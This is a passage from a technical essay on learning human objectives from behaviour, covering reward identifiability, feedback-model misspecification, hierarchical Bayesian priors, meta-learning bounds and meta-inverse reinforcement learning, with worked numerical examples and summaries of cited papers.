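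3. The same reversal works on the true pair. If (p, R) is correct, then (−p, −R) fits equally well and is almost equally short, where −p means running p on the negative of the reward function it receives.
4. The true pair is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to separate what people want from their biases, with exact sizes for each bias. In one experiment that the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

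Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. A true explanation 20 bits longer than a wrong one therefore starts with odds of about a million to one against it, and observed behaviour can't improve those odds if both explanations fit it.

The first three steps assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0", and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages. The fourth step is a conjecture. It is supported by the fact that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the policy doesn't seem to contain the answer. Step 3 is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false, because it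 means a simplicity prior cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

### What stays hidden when the feedback model is right

Even if the designers know the feedback model exactly, part of the reward function may not be identifiable, which means that unlimited data of that kind can't determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined.

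| Data | What remains open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly rational person | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Moving reward between earlier and later steps, or between the possible results of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the overall scale, and in some environments nearly everything except the order of the rewards |
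| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the objective than error-free ones. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their error rate shows how much better one option is, not just which one is better. This works only if the assumed formula relating error rate to difference in value is exactly right.

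Reward can move between steps without changing the choice it predicts. Suppose a person at home can take a reward of 6 at once, or walk through a park to a café. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate, γ = 0.9. Under reward function A, arriving at the café is worth 10 and the park is worth nothing, so the walk is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under B, reaching the park is worth 5.4 and the café 4, so the walk is worth 5.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 9. Both functions predict that the person will choose the walk, so watching them leave for the café every day won't show whether they enjoy the park.

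Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom of this kind remains. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer has 30 numbers from which to find 40. The missing 10 are the long-term values of the states. An observer can choose any value v(s) for each state s and still explain the behaviour with

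f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here f is the reward for action a in state s, λ measures how random the person's choices are, and T gives the probability that the action leads to state s′.

This ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to find the best plan for the same environment and discount rate, but it can cause harm if either changes. If γ falls to 0.5, the walk is worth 5 under A and 7.4 under B, so the person should stay at home under A and go under B.

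Changed probabilities can be just as harmful. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability, and the person's use of it shows that pressing the button is worth 2 on average. Tea could be worth 4 and coffee 0, or the other way round. If a new machine gives tea 90% of the time, pressing its button is worth 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on an action's result as well as on the action, the data place no limit on the expected reward of any action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. A robot that learns a reward function in simulation and uses it in a real building could face this problem.

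Seeing behaviour at both discount rates would separate A from B, because someone who discounts at 0.5 would stay at home under A and walk under B. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to an added constant, which makes no difference to behaviour. Their proof assumes that the reward function is the same in both cases and that the feedback model is correct. Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because those pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment.

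### When the feedback model is slightly wrong

No feedback model describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked which errors in the model still let a learner find a good enough reward function from unlimited data. Their learner assumes a model f, but people actually behave according to g. It infers a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward function. R′ is good enough if the same actions are optimal under R′ and R.

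If the learner assumes that people are perfectly rational, any error in its model can lead it to the wrong conclusion about which actions are best. If it uses Ramachandran and Amir's noisy model instead, it still identifies the best actions as long as people take the best action more often than any other and take every action sometimes. If it must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only safe error is a wrong value of α, which just multiplies every reward by a constant. None of the standard models guarantees that the learner will identify the best actions if it has the wrong discount rate or the wrong probabilities for what actions lead to.

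A wrong discount rate may seem like a minor error, since designers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. Two functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well at one discount rate can be a distance of 1 apart at any other rate, however close. (The exception is an environment where actions never affect what happens next.)

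The walk to the café shows how this is possible. Let reward function C give −900 for reaching the park and 1,010 for reaching the café. At γ = 0.9 the walk is worth −900 + 909 = 9, as before. At γ = 0.89 it is worth −900 + 898.9 = −1.1, so under C the person should stay at home, although A still values the walk at 8.9. This small change in γ reverses the decision under C because its two large rewards almost cancel.

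Few people would consider C a plausible account of a walk through a park, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would give it little weight. Skalse and Abate's guarantees cover the worst case among all reward functions, and they acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the negative results may not hold if designers can rule some of those functions out. Still, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error in the feedback model can leave the learner with a badly wrong reward function. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour produced large errors and better models reduced them. A more accurate feedback model is therefore worth having, but being nearly correct does not guarantee that it gives a nearly correct objective.

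### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner as well as the reward function. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that doesn't know people tend to underestimate how long such tasks take might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it.

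Given the impossibility result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately:

- **Known rewards for some tasks.** A neural network learned to imitate the planner from 7,000 examples with known reward functions. The researchers then held the network fixed and inferred the reward functions for another 1,000.
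- **Nearly rational behaviour.** The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal planners. It then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour, without any known rewards.

Simulated demonstrators moved around random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One planned perfectly and five had biases, such as giving in to nearby temptations, looking only a few steps ahead or misjudging risks. Each of the six also had a noisy version. To score a method, the researchers planned with the reward function it had inferred and measured the true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

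| Method | Average score over the 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, starting from a random planner | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, the network that started from a random planner learned an almost useless reward function, yet it predicted 72.4% of the actions on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from a rational planner.

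All five methods in the table used a neural network that only approximates planning. An exact planning algorithm that assumed rationality scored 98.1% on the perfectly rational demonstrator, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more than learning the biases gained. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did better on all six noise-free demonstrators, including the biased ones, but it scored only 8.7% on the noisily rational one and averaged 71.9% overall. The study did not test real people, and both learning methods assume that a demonstrator has the same biases in every task, which may well not be true of real people.

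### Learning from doubtful cases

Laidlaw and Russell offer a more optimistic result for the doctor whose decisions in doubtful cases reveal c, the probability of a heart attack at which the doctor starts treatment. If patients' probabilities of a heart attack are evenly spread, an observer needs about 74 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fall near c, the observer needs about 740.

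Doubtful cases also let the observer find c despite some biases. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, ignoring other tests. If the observer knows this, it can work out the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone, and c is then as easy to find as before. If the observer doesn't know which tests the doctor ignores, it can often still find both them and c. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Finding both also requires a technical condition on how different the possible decision rules are.

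*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case in which a person's bias helps an observer learn about rewards. The person is near a hole, with two rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

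These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which excludes a doctor who wants sick patients to go untreated. They also assume that the doctor uses the best rule based on the information the doctor considers, and that the observer knows how test results relate to heart attacks. If the observer assumes only that the doctor is nearly optimal, instead of assuming the specific bias, c can't be identified exactly, even with unlimited data.

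### What it takes to break the tie

One reply to the impossibility result is that we know a lot about people before we observe any particular choice. Even one modest fact can help. Suppose the checked draft takes 25 minutes longer than the quick one, instead of 15. The care-first person chooses the checked draft 61% of the time. The anti-rational person who doesn't mind mistakes chooses it 91% of the time, because the longer wait makes it worse and this person tends to choose worse options. A few dozen such choices would distinguish the two explanations.

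But the formula assumes that everyone dislikes waiting. If the assistant also considers people who enjoy both waiting and mistakes, it can't distinguish an anti-rational one from the care-first person, because the two behave identically at every waiting time. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption that excludes such people a normative assumption. It concerns what people want or what counts as rational, and behaviour alone can't establish it. They point out that people routinely agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions.

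I would not conclude from the theorem that learning preferences is hopeless.

The assumption about waiting is simple and almost certainly true of most people. From it we can infer the direction of the person's preferences, but not how much of their behaviour in a hurried week is due to the deadline. Answering more detailed questions like that requires more specific assumptions.

Richer evidence also requires assumptions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell which explanation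 was right, but only if they knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour. Asking Alice would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that she is honest and understands her own motives.

Recent research on language models mostly makes the feedback model more flexible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the standard model assumes everyone who compares answers has the same preferences. A common improvement gives each person a separate rationality parameter (the α used here), but keeps it the same in every situation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the parameter depend on the context and learns it together with the reward function, alternating between the two. It proves that this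 procedure converges and derives confidence bounds for the rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that earlier methods of this type adjust the parameter to the overall situation, whereas a bias may depend on the particular answers a person is comparing.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the earlier results about multiple environments in practice by selecting both the environments and the kinds of feedback that narrow down the reward function most. Its rationality parameter can't be negative, so the model excludes anti-rational people.

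*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the features of an answer that determine its reward, up to a reversible change in how it represents them. This identifiability result assumes that the learner sees data from environments that differ only in irrelevant features, and that the relevant features affect the reward in the same way in every environment. It could help a reward model ignore length, for example, if long answers earn high ratings in some environments but not in others. But if raters in every environment reward flattery, flattery counts as a relevant feature, and data from more environments of the same kind won't remove it.

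## How can a learner learn its own prior, and what does each extra level add?

The drafting assistant's assumption that people dislike waiting came from outside its data, as did the 80% and 30% in its feedback model. Somebody has to supply such assumptions if an assistant only ever observes one person, but an assistant that observes many people can learn some of these assumptions because what those people have in common recurs in its data.

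Hierarchical Bayesian models learn a prior by giving it a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible priors, which the learner updates with Bayes' rule. The learner finds out how cases resemble one another, so it needs less evidence in the next case. But it still can't learn about something if no case gives evidence about it. If nobody's behaviour distinguishes a goal from its exact opposite, observing more people won't help the learner tell the two apart.

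### Bags of marbles

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but here they can reasonably conclude that the rest are black too. This conclusion rests on the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis.

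*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed how a learner could acquire such a belief from data. Its levels match the numbering used here if each bag stands for a person and the bag's mix of colours stands for that person's objective.

| Level | Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | y | The marbles drawn from each bag | Observed |
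| 1 | θ | The share of each colour in one bag | Learned separately for each bag |
| 2 | α and β | How mixed bags tend to be, and the colour shares across the whole stack | Learned from all the bags together |
| 3 | λ | The average α that the learner expects before it sees any marbles | Set to 1 by hand |

A small α means that most bags are nearly uniform, and a large α means that every bag has about the same mix as the stack. (It is unrelated to the α that measured a person's rationality earlier.) If β is the share of black marbles in the stack, then after one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black is

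(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

With β = 0.5, this is 0.99 if α is 0.02, 0.75 if α is 1, and 0.50 if α is 100. The same marble can therefore be nearly conclusive or nearly uninformative depending on the stack, and the learner has to work out from the earlier bags which kind of stack it has.

Kemp and colleagues tested the model on a problem that psychologists had given to people in 1983. Participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. The model was first given data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the other half. Obesity varied within tribes, with rates from 10% to 40%. After one observation of a brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of that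 tribe had brown skin. It needed many more observations to predict that most of them were obese.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary Bayesian model in which α and β stay fixed at their prior averages. That model learns about each tribe separately, so the 20 earlier tribes can't affect its prediction for a new one. In both cases, it predicted that 75% of the new tribe would share the feature, as the formula gives for α = 1 and β = 0.5.

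The fixed model could have made the same predictions with the right prior over all the tribes at once, but that prior would have been very complicated. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Brewer, 2026) describes a hierarchy as an indirect way of assigning such a prior, under which learning about one case usually provides information about the others.

How the evidence is spread matters as much as how much of it there is. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles, always from uniform bags, and varied the number of bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model could predict those two bags well but was uncertain about bags in general. With two marbles from each of 32 bags, it became most confident that bags are uniform. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about α, because a single marble can't match or differ from another in its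 bag. By the same reasoning, an assistant estimating how consistent its users are should look at two choices from each of many people, because single choices wouldn't help, even from a million people.

Some evidence suggests that children learn like this. In a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with two objects from each of four made-up categories. Each category had a name, and its objects had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. The researchers then showed the children an object from a fifth category and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three choices. The children picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, a preference that children don't normally show even at 19 months. The hierarchical model, given the same eight objects, also preferred shape. But children who had the same training without the names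 failed the test with new categories. The model predicts that they should have passed if they understood which objects belonged together, and Kemp and colleagues suggest that perhaps they didn't understand this.

### Ten people and an eleventh

Suppose the drafting assistant considers two hypotheses about its users as a group. Under U, each person always makes the same choice, and half of them always pick the checked draft. Under M, everyone chooses at random each time. The assistant initially considers U and M equally likely.

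Ten people each make two choices, and in every case the two choices match. A match is certain under U and has a probability of one half under M, so ten matches favour U by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. An eleventh person now picks the checked draft once. The probability that this person will pick it again is

(1,024/1,025) × 1 + (1/1,025) × 0.5 ≈ 0.9995.

Without the first ten people, the probability would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The eleventh person's choice is equally likely under U and M, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and all the confidence above 0.75 comes from the first ten people.

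The assistant would have lost this confidence if the tenth person had picked one draft of each kind. U makes such a pair impossible, so its probability would have dropped to zero. The assistant would then have been certain that everyone chooses at random, despite nine matching pairs out of ten, and would have given each kind of draft a probability of 0.5 for the eleventh person's next choice.

The list of hypotheses causes this absurd conclusion. We can add a third, F, under which each person has a favourite and picks it 90% of the time. Two choices then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Nine matches and one mismatch favour F over M by about 31 to 1, and the assistant predicts the eleventh person's next choice with probability 0.81. Kemp and colleagues' model can accommodate an occasional mismatch because α can take any positive value.

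Their model still depends on what its designers put in. After seeing only black bags and white bags, a learner might believe that all the marbles in a bag share one colour, or that each bag is either all black or all white. Drawing a green marble from a new bag distinguishes the two beliefs, but only if the model included green as a possible colour from the start. For the children's task, the researchers allowed for ten shapes, more than the training objects had. Kemp and colleagues point out that a learning system's design determines in advance every hypothesis it could ever come to believe, even if the system appears to invent new ones as it learns.

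U, M and F also describe only what people pick. Someone who always picks the checked draft out of habit fits U just as well as someone who prefers it.

### How much other tasks help

Baxter's theorems from the 1990s give the number of tasks and examples that are enough for learning to learn. The learner gets m labelled examples of each of n tasks, such as recognising n different faces. In the first of his two models, it then searches a family of candidate rule sets and picks the one that scores best on those examples.

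Baxter proves that if n and m are both large enough, with high probability a set's average loss on new tasks is at most slightly higher than its average loss in training. Both numbers matter because a million pictures of Mary wouldn't show which features are useful for recognising faces in general, and neither would one picture each of a million people.

He then applies this to a neural network that first reduces each picture to k features and then combines them to give an answer. All tasks share the W weights that compute the features, while each task has k weights of its own for combining them. For a given accuracy, the number of examples that each task needs is at most of the order of

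O(k + W/n),

where O( ) means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The tasks divide the effort of learning the shared weights between them, and each pays in full only for its own k weights. If there are 10 features and 100,000 shared weights, the formula gives 100,010 for a single task, 1,010 per task for 100 tasks and 20 per task for 10,000 tasks. Once the features are in place, a new task needs only about k examples.

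If the tasks share no weights to learn (W = 0), learning them together brings no benefit. The bound also covers only the tasks in the training set. Baxter's theorem guarantees that the features will also work for new tasks only if the number of training tasks grows in proportion to W. If each user of an assistant counts as a task, that guarantee would require at least on the order of 100,000 users for a network with 100,000 shared weights, though fewer might work in practice.

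The guarantee also applies only to the average loss across tasks. Baxter notes that it allows very poor results on some tasks but limits how common they can be. If the best available rule has an average loss of 0.02, at most 10% of tasks can have a loss of 0.2 or more. For an assistant, those tasks could come from a group of people whose priorities differ from everyone else's.

An upper bound can't prove that many tasks are better than one, since a single task might need far fewer examples than the bound allows. Baxter's second model, which is a hierarchical Bayesian one, fills this gap. Nature draws each task from a true prior, and the learner starts with a hyperprior over the possible priors. Its score is the extra information it needs to encode each new example, compared with someone who knows the task exactly. Over m examples per task, the total for each task comes to roughly

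(log m / 2) × (a + b/n),

where a is the number of quantities specific to a task and b the number that all tasks share. A learner that knew the true prior from the start would need (log m / 2) × a. The difference is the price of not knowing the prior, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Because this is an approximate equality for large m and not just a bound, it does show that additional tasks help. They help most when b is much larger than a, so that each task is simple once the learner knows what the tasks have in common.

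### Hyper-bias

In machine learning, bias can mean whatever makes a learner favour some answers over others before it sees data. No learner can generalise without it. Baxter's learner acquires its bias from the tasks, but somebody has to choose the family of rule sets, or the set of possible priors, available to it. He calls this choice the hyper-bias.

The designer still has to choose a hyper-bias, but Baxter argues that it can be much weaker than the bias it replaces. Designers used to pick features for recognising faces by hand, which is very difficult. It is much easier to assume that some small set of useful features exists and let the learner find them. Similarly, in the marbles example, a designer can assume that bags have some typical degree of mixing without knowing what it is.

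This seems right, but a weaker assumption can still be false. If no small set of features works for the environment, whichever set the learner finds will be poor, and more tasks won't fix that.

The loss function l stays fixed in Baxter's first model, and in his second, the distribution of the examples is taken as the truth to be predicted. Even 10,000 tasks therefore provide no evidence about whether l is the right loss or whether the labels record what people want.

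### Less information further up

Each extra level is one step further from the data. The marbles depend on α and β only through the contents of the bags, so anyone who knew exactly what was in every bag would learn nothing more about α and β from drawing marbles. So the data can't contain more information about a higher level than about the level below it.

The proof is short. Let y be the data, θ the lower level and h the higher one, and let I(y; θ) be the mutual information between y and θ, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The information that y carries about both levels together can be split in two ways:

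I(y; θ, h) = I(y; θ) + I(y; h | θ) = I(y; h) + I(y; θ | h).

The term I(y; h | θ) is zero because y depends on h only through θ. So I(y; h) = I(y; θ) − I(y; θ | h). Since information is never negative, I(y; h) is at most I(y; θ). The same argument applies at each higher level.

This is a case of the data processing inequality. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives the example of a measurement, where processing the result can't add information about the thing measured. The statisticians Goel and DeGroot worked out the inequality's consequences for hierarchical models in 1981. The limit holds for each set of observations as well as on average, according to *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019), which compares how far the data move the learner's beliefs at each level.

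The equation also implies that, because I(y; h | θ) is zero, the data carry exactly as much information about both levels together as about the lower level alone. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (2025) uses this to show that adding unknown hyperparameters (quantities such as α and β, which describe a prior) doesn't change the limit on how well anyone can reconstruct a network from data. An extra level therefore extracts no more information from the data, but it changes how the learner spreads what it has learned across cases.

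In the example with U and M, the lower level is what kind of chooser a person is: always checked, always quick, or random. Two choices by one person provide on average 0.81 bits of information about that, but only 0.31 bits about whether U or M is true. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.)

### The blessing of abstraction

A learner often acquires general knowledge before specific knowledge, because it can learn one general fact from many cases.

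Suppose 50 people make two choices each, and the choices match for 41 people and differ for nine. This favours F, under which people have a favourite, over M, under which they choose at random, by about 65,000 to 1. The assistant is now practically certain about people in general, but it is still completely uncertain which draft is the favourite for each of the nine. The data contain more information about the 50 individuals than about F and M, but that information is spread over 50 questions instead of one.

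Noah Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, named this effect the blessing of abstraction. Their simulated learner observed 50 small systems, each with four variables. It had to work out which variable influenced which in each system, and the general laws that all the systems obeyed. One law was that nothing inside a system affects an intervention, which is a variable that someone sets from outside. There were 691 possible sets of laws and, for each system, 543 possible patterns of influence.

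In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it did as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start. Every theory had the same prior probability, and there were more theories than patterns, so the learner did not find the correct theory early simply because it was easier to find.

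Observing more systems helped learning more than observing each system more times. With the total number of observations held constant, learning was very slow with only five systems. Learning with 500 systems had caught up with the other conditions after three observations of each system.

The learner also had help from two visible features on each variable, one of which marked every intervention. When neither feature marked any interventions, learning was extremely slow, but two features that each marked a different quarter of them worked almost as well as one that marked them all. The learner was also given a language for stating laws, and the true theory was always among the theories it could consider. Goodman and colleagues count both the language and the learning mechanism as significant built-in structure. Their simulation is good evidence that a learner can pick up abstract knowledge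 quickly, but someone must first give it a language that can express that knowledge.

Which level the learner masters first depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose the assistant has estimated w, the number of minutes a person would wait to avoid one mistake, for each of 20 users, with a typical error of 5 minutes (a variance of 25). If users' true values have a variance of τ², the estimated average for users in general has a variance of

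(τ² + 25) / 20.

If users are fairly similar, with τ = 5, the typical error of the average is 1.6 minutes, so the assistant knows users in general better than it knows any one of them. If they are very different, with τ = 30, the error is 6.8 minutes, and the assistant knows each user better than it knows users in general. The two typical errors, for the average and for a single user, are equal when τ is about 22.

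In an experiment published in 2016, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman produced both fast and slow learning of abstract knowledge in the same kind of task by changing only how dispersed the specific cases were. He attributes the blessing of abstraction to the larger effective sample at the abstract level, which combines many cases. This advantage depends on the cases lying close to the general pattern, and data are more informative about lower levels, which works against it. An assistant with very varied users should therefore learn about each user sooner than about users in general.

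### When an extra level helps

An extra level can also make estimates worse. In *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025) worked out when this happens in a simple setting. There are d groups, such as hospitals in a medical trial, each with its own true effect and n noisy measurements. They compare two models that pull each group's estimate towards a common centre to reduce the influence of noise. The shallower model fixes the centre at 0, and the deeper one learns it from all the groups.

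They measure the total squared error, averaged over the true effects that nature might produce. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between the true effects of any two groups. If ρ is high, the groups tend to lie on the same side of zero in any one data set, and the deeper model can discover where. For 20 groups with one measurement each, their formulas give these errors:

| Correlation between groups (ρ) | Each group on its own | Centre fixed at 0 | Centre learned |
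|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| Close to 1 | 20 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

When the groups are independent, 0 is the best centre, and the deeper model has to use some of its data to learn this. That makes it slightly worse in this case, but it is much better when the groups are closely related. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the deeper model becomes better at exactly one value of ρ, which is of order 1/d, so even a slight correlation is enough when there are many groups.

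This supports the common belief that deeper hierarchies share information better, but only for one extra quantity in a model with bell-shaped distributions. Ghosh and colleagues warn that each additional layer requires more computing and adds hyperparameters that the data may barely determine, which makes the results more sensitive to the prior. Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005), in *Posterior propriety and admissibility of hyperpriors in normal hierarchical models*, go further, warning that people often choose hyperpriors casually and that the effects of those choices can multiply as the number of hyperparameters grows. In extreme but not uncommon cases, the posterior isn't a valid probability distribution.

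The prior at the top can do harm even though it is far from the data. Kemp and colleagues found that their model's general behaviour hardly depended on λ, but they had two hyperparameters to learn for each feature and a lot of evidence about both. A designer who adds levels without adding many varied cases is mostly adding assumptions.

### Learning a prior by gradient descent

Exact Bayesian calculation is out of reach for large neural networks. One widely used alternative is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It learns a good starting point for the network's weights in four steps:

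1. Begin with one set of starting weights for all tasks.
2. For each task, adjust a copy of those weights with one or a few steps of gradient descent on a small sample. (Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.)
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on other examples from the same task.
4. Change the starting weights to lower that loss, averaged over tasks, and repeat.

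*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that this procedure has an implicit prior over each task's weights, centred on the starting weights. Because the system takes only a few steps, the adjusted weights stay close to the start, just as a Bayesian estimate from little data stays close to the prior.

Suppose the starting value for w is 20 and the value that best fits a new user's data is 40. One step that covers a quarter of the distance gives 25. A Bayesian learner would also arrive at 25 if it had a bell-shaped prior centred on 20, with a variance one third as large as that of the noise in the data. A second step that covers a quarter of the remaining distance gives 28.75, which corresponds to a wider prior. The number and size of the steps determine how much weight the system gives its prior, and in the usual version of MAML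 a designer chooses both.

The match is exact for linear regression with squared error. It is looser for neural networks, where the adjusted weights are the most probable ones nearby under some implied posterior but not necessarily the most probable overall.

MAML keeps one best value where a full hierarchical model would keep a probability distribution, both for each task's weights and for the prior at the top. Using a single best value for the prior is called empirical Bayes, and it matters most when the learner has seen few tasks. Suppose the assistant has seen one matching pair of choices, which favours U over M by 2 to 1. A full Bayesian learner gives U a probability of 2/3 and predicts a new person's second choice from the first with probability 0.83. A learner that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis picks U and predicts with probability 1. After ten matching pairs, the full Bayesian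 learner predicts with probability 0.9995, so the shortcut makes almost no difference.

Grant and colleagues partly fixed this with a method called LLAMA, which replaces the single value for each task's weights with a bell-shaped distribution around that value. The distribution's width depends on how sharply the loss rises on either side. They first tested LLAMA on wave-shaped curves, giving it ten points from each new curve. When all ten points came from an uninformative part of the curve, its predictions spread out more, as they should.

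Another test used a standard image task, in which the system sees one picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and then sorts new pictures into those categories. LLAMA got 49.4% right and MAML 48.7%, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that LLAMA is more accurate. Training took nine hours for LLAMA and five for MAML.

LLAMA doesn't change the top level, where the starting weights are still a single set of numbers with no record of how much experience went into them. An assistant trained this way on two users would trust its prior as firmly as one trained on 2,000, and would have no more reason than the other to ask a new user a question.

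## Does experience with other people and tasks narrow down a new objective?

Experience with earlier users can save a new user a lot of explaining, provided the new user resembles them. Suppose 200 earlier users have taught the drafting assistant that w, the wait people accept to avoid a mistake, averages 25 minutes and typically varies by 7.5, so nearly everyone falls between 10 and 40. Each piece of feedback from a new user gives an estimate of w with a typical error of 15 minutes. After n pieces of feedback that average x, the assistant's best estimate is

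(4 × 25 + n × x) / (4 + n).

Experience with the earlier users therefore helps the assistant as much as four pieces of feedback from the new user. After one piece of feedback, the assistant's typical error is 6.7 minutes. It would need five pieces to do as well without the earlier users.

The objective in this example is one number, but researchers have built the same kind of hierarchical model for whole reward functions, first in small decision problems and later for robots and language models.

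### A distribution over reward functions

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treated each task, or each person doing the same task, as a draw from an unknown population. Their model works as follows:

1. A hyperprior η, which the designer chooses, gives a probability to each possible population.
2. A population has a distribution over reward functions and a distribution over α, which measures how consistently people act on their rewards.
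3. Person m has a reward function R_m and a consistency α_m, both drawn from those distributions.
4. In state s, person m takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(α_m × Q*(s, a, R_m)), as in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

The learner sees only the actions, and infers the population and everyone's reward functions from them together.

The researchers tested this on random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each task. With 20 tasks, the hierarchical model led to better plans than a model that learned one reward function for all of them. As tasks were added, its advantage grew, and the single-reward model slowly got worse because it had to fit one function to different goals. The test favoured the hierarchical model, though, since the researchers had generated the tasks from a hierarchy of the same kind.

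R_m belongs to level 1. Level 2 consists of a prior, which is the population's distribution over reward functions, and a feedback model, which is the formula in step 4. The model learns the prior, but the designer supplies the formula. The model also learns α, but only positive values, which excludes anti-rational people. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the formula awkward and hard to justify. Their alternative assumes only that each person's behaviour comes within some distance of the best possible, with a prior over that distance. The designer then has to choose that prior instead of the formula.

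### Five demonstrations, with and without a learned prior

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) learned a prior for reward functions that take images as input. They used MAML to train starting weights that, once adapted to a few demonstrations of a task, give a reward function that makes the task's other demonstrations probable. The feedback model is that a demonstrator takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(total reward).

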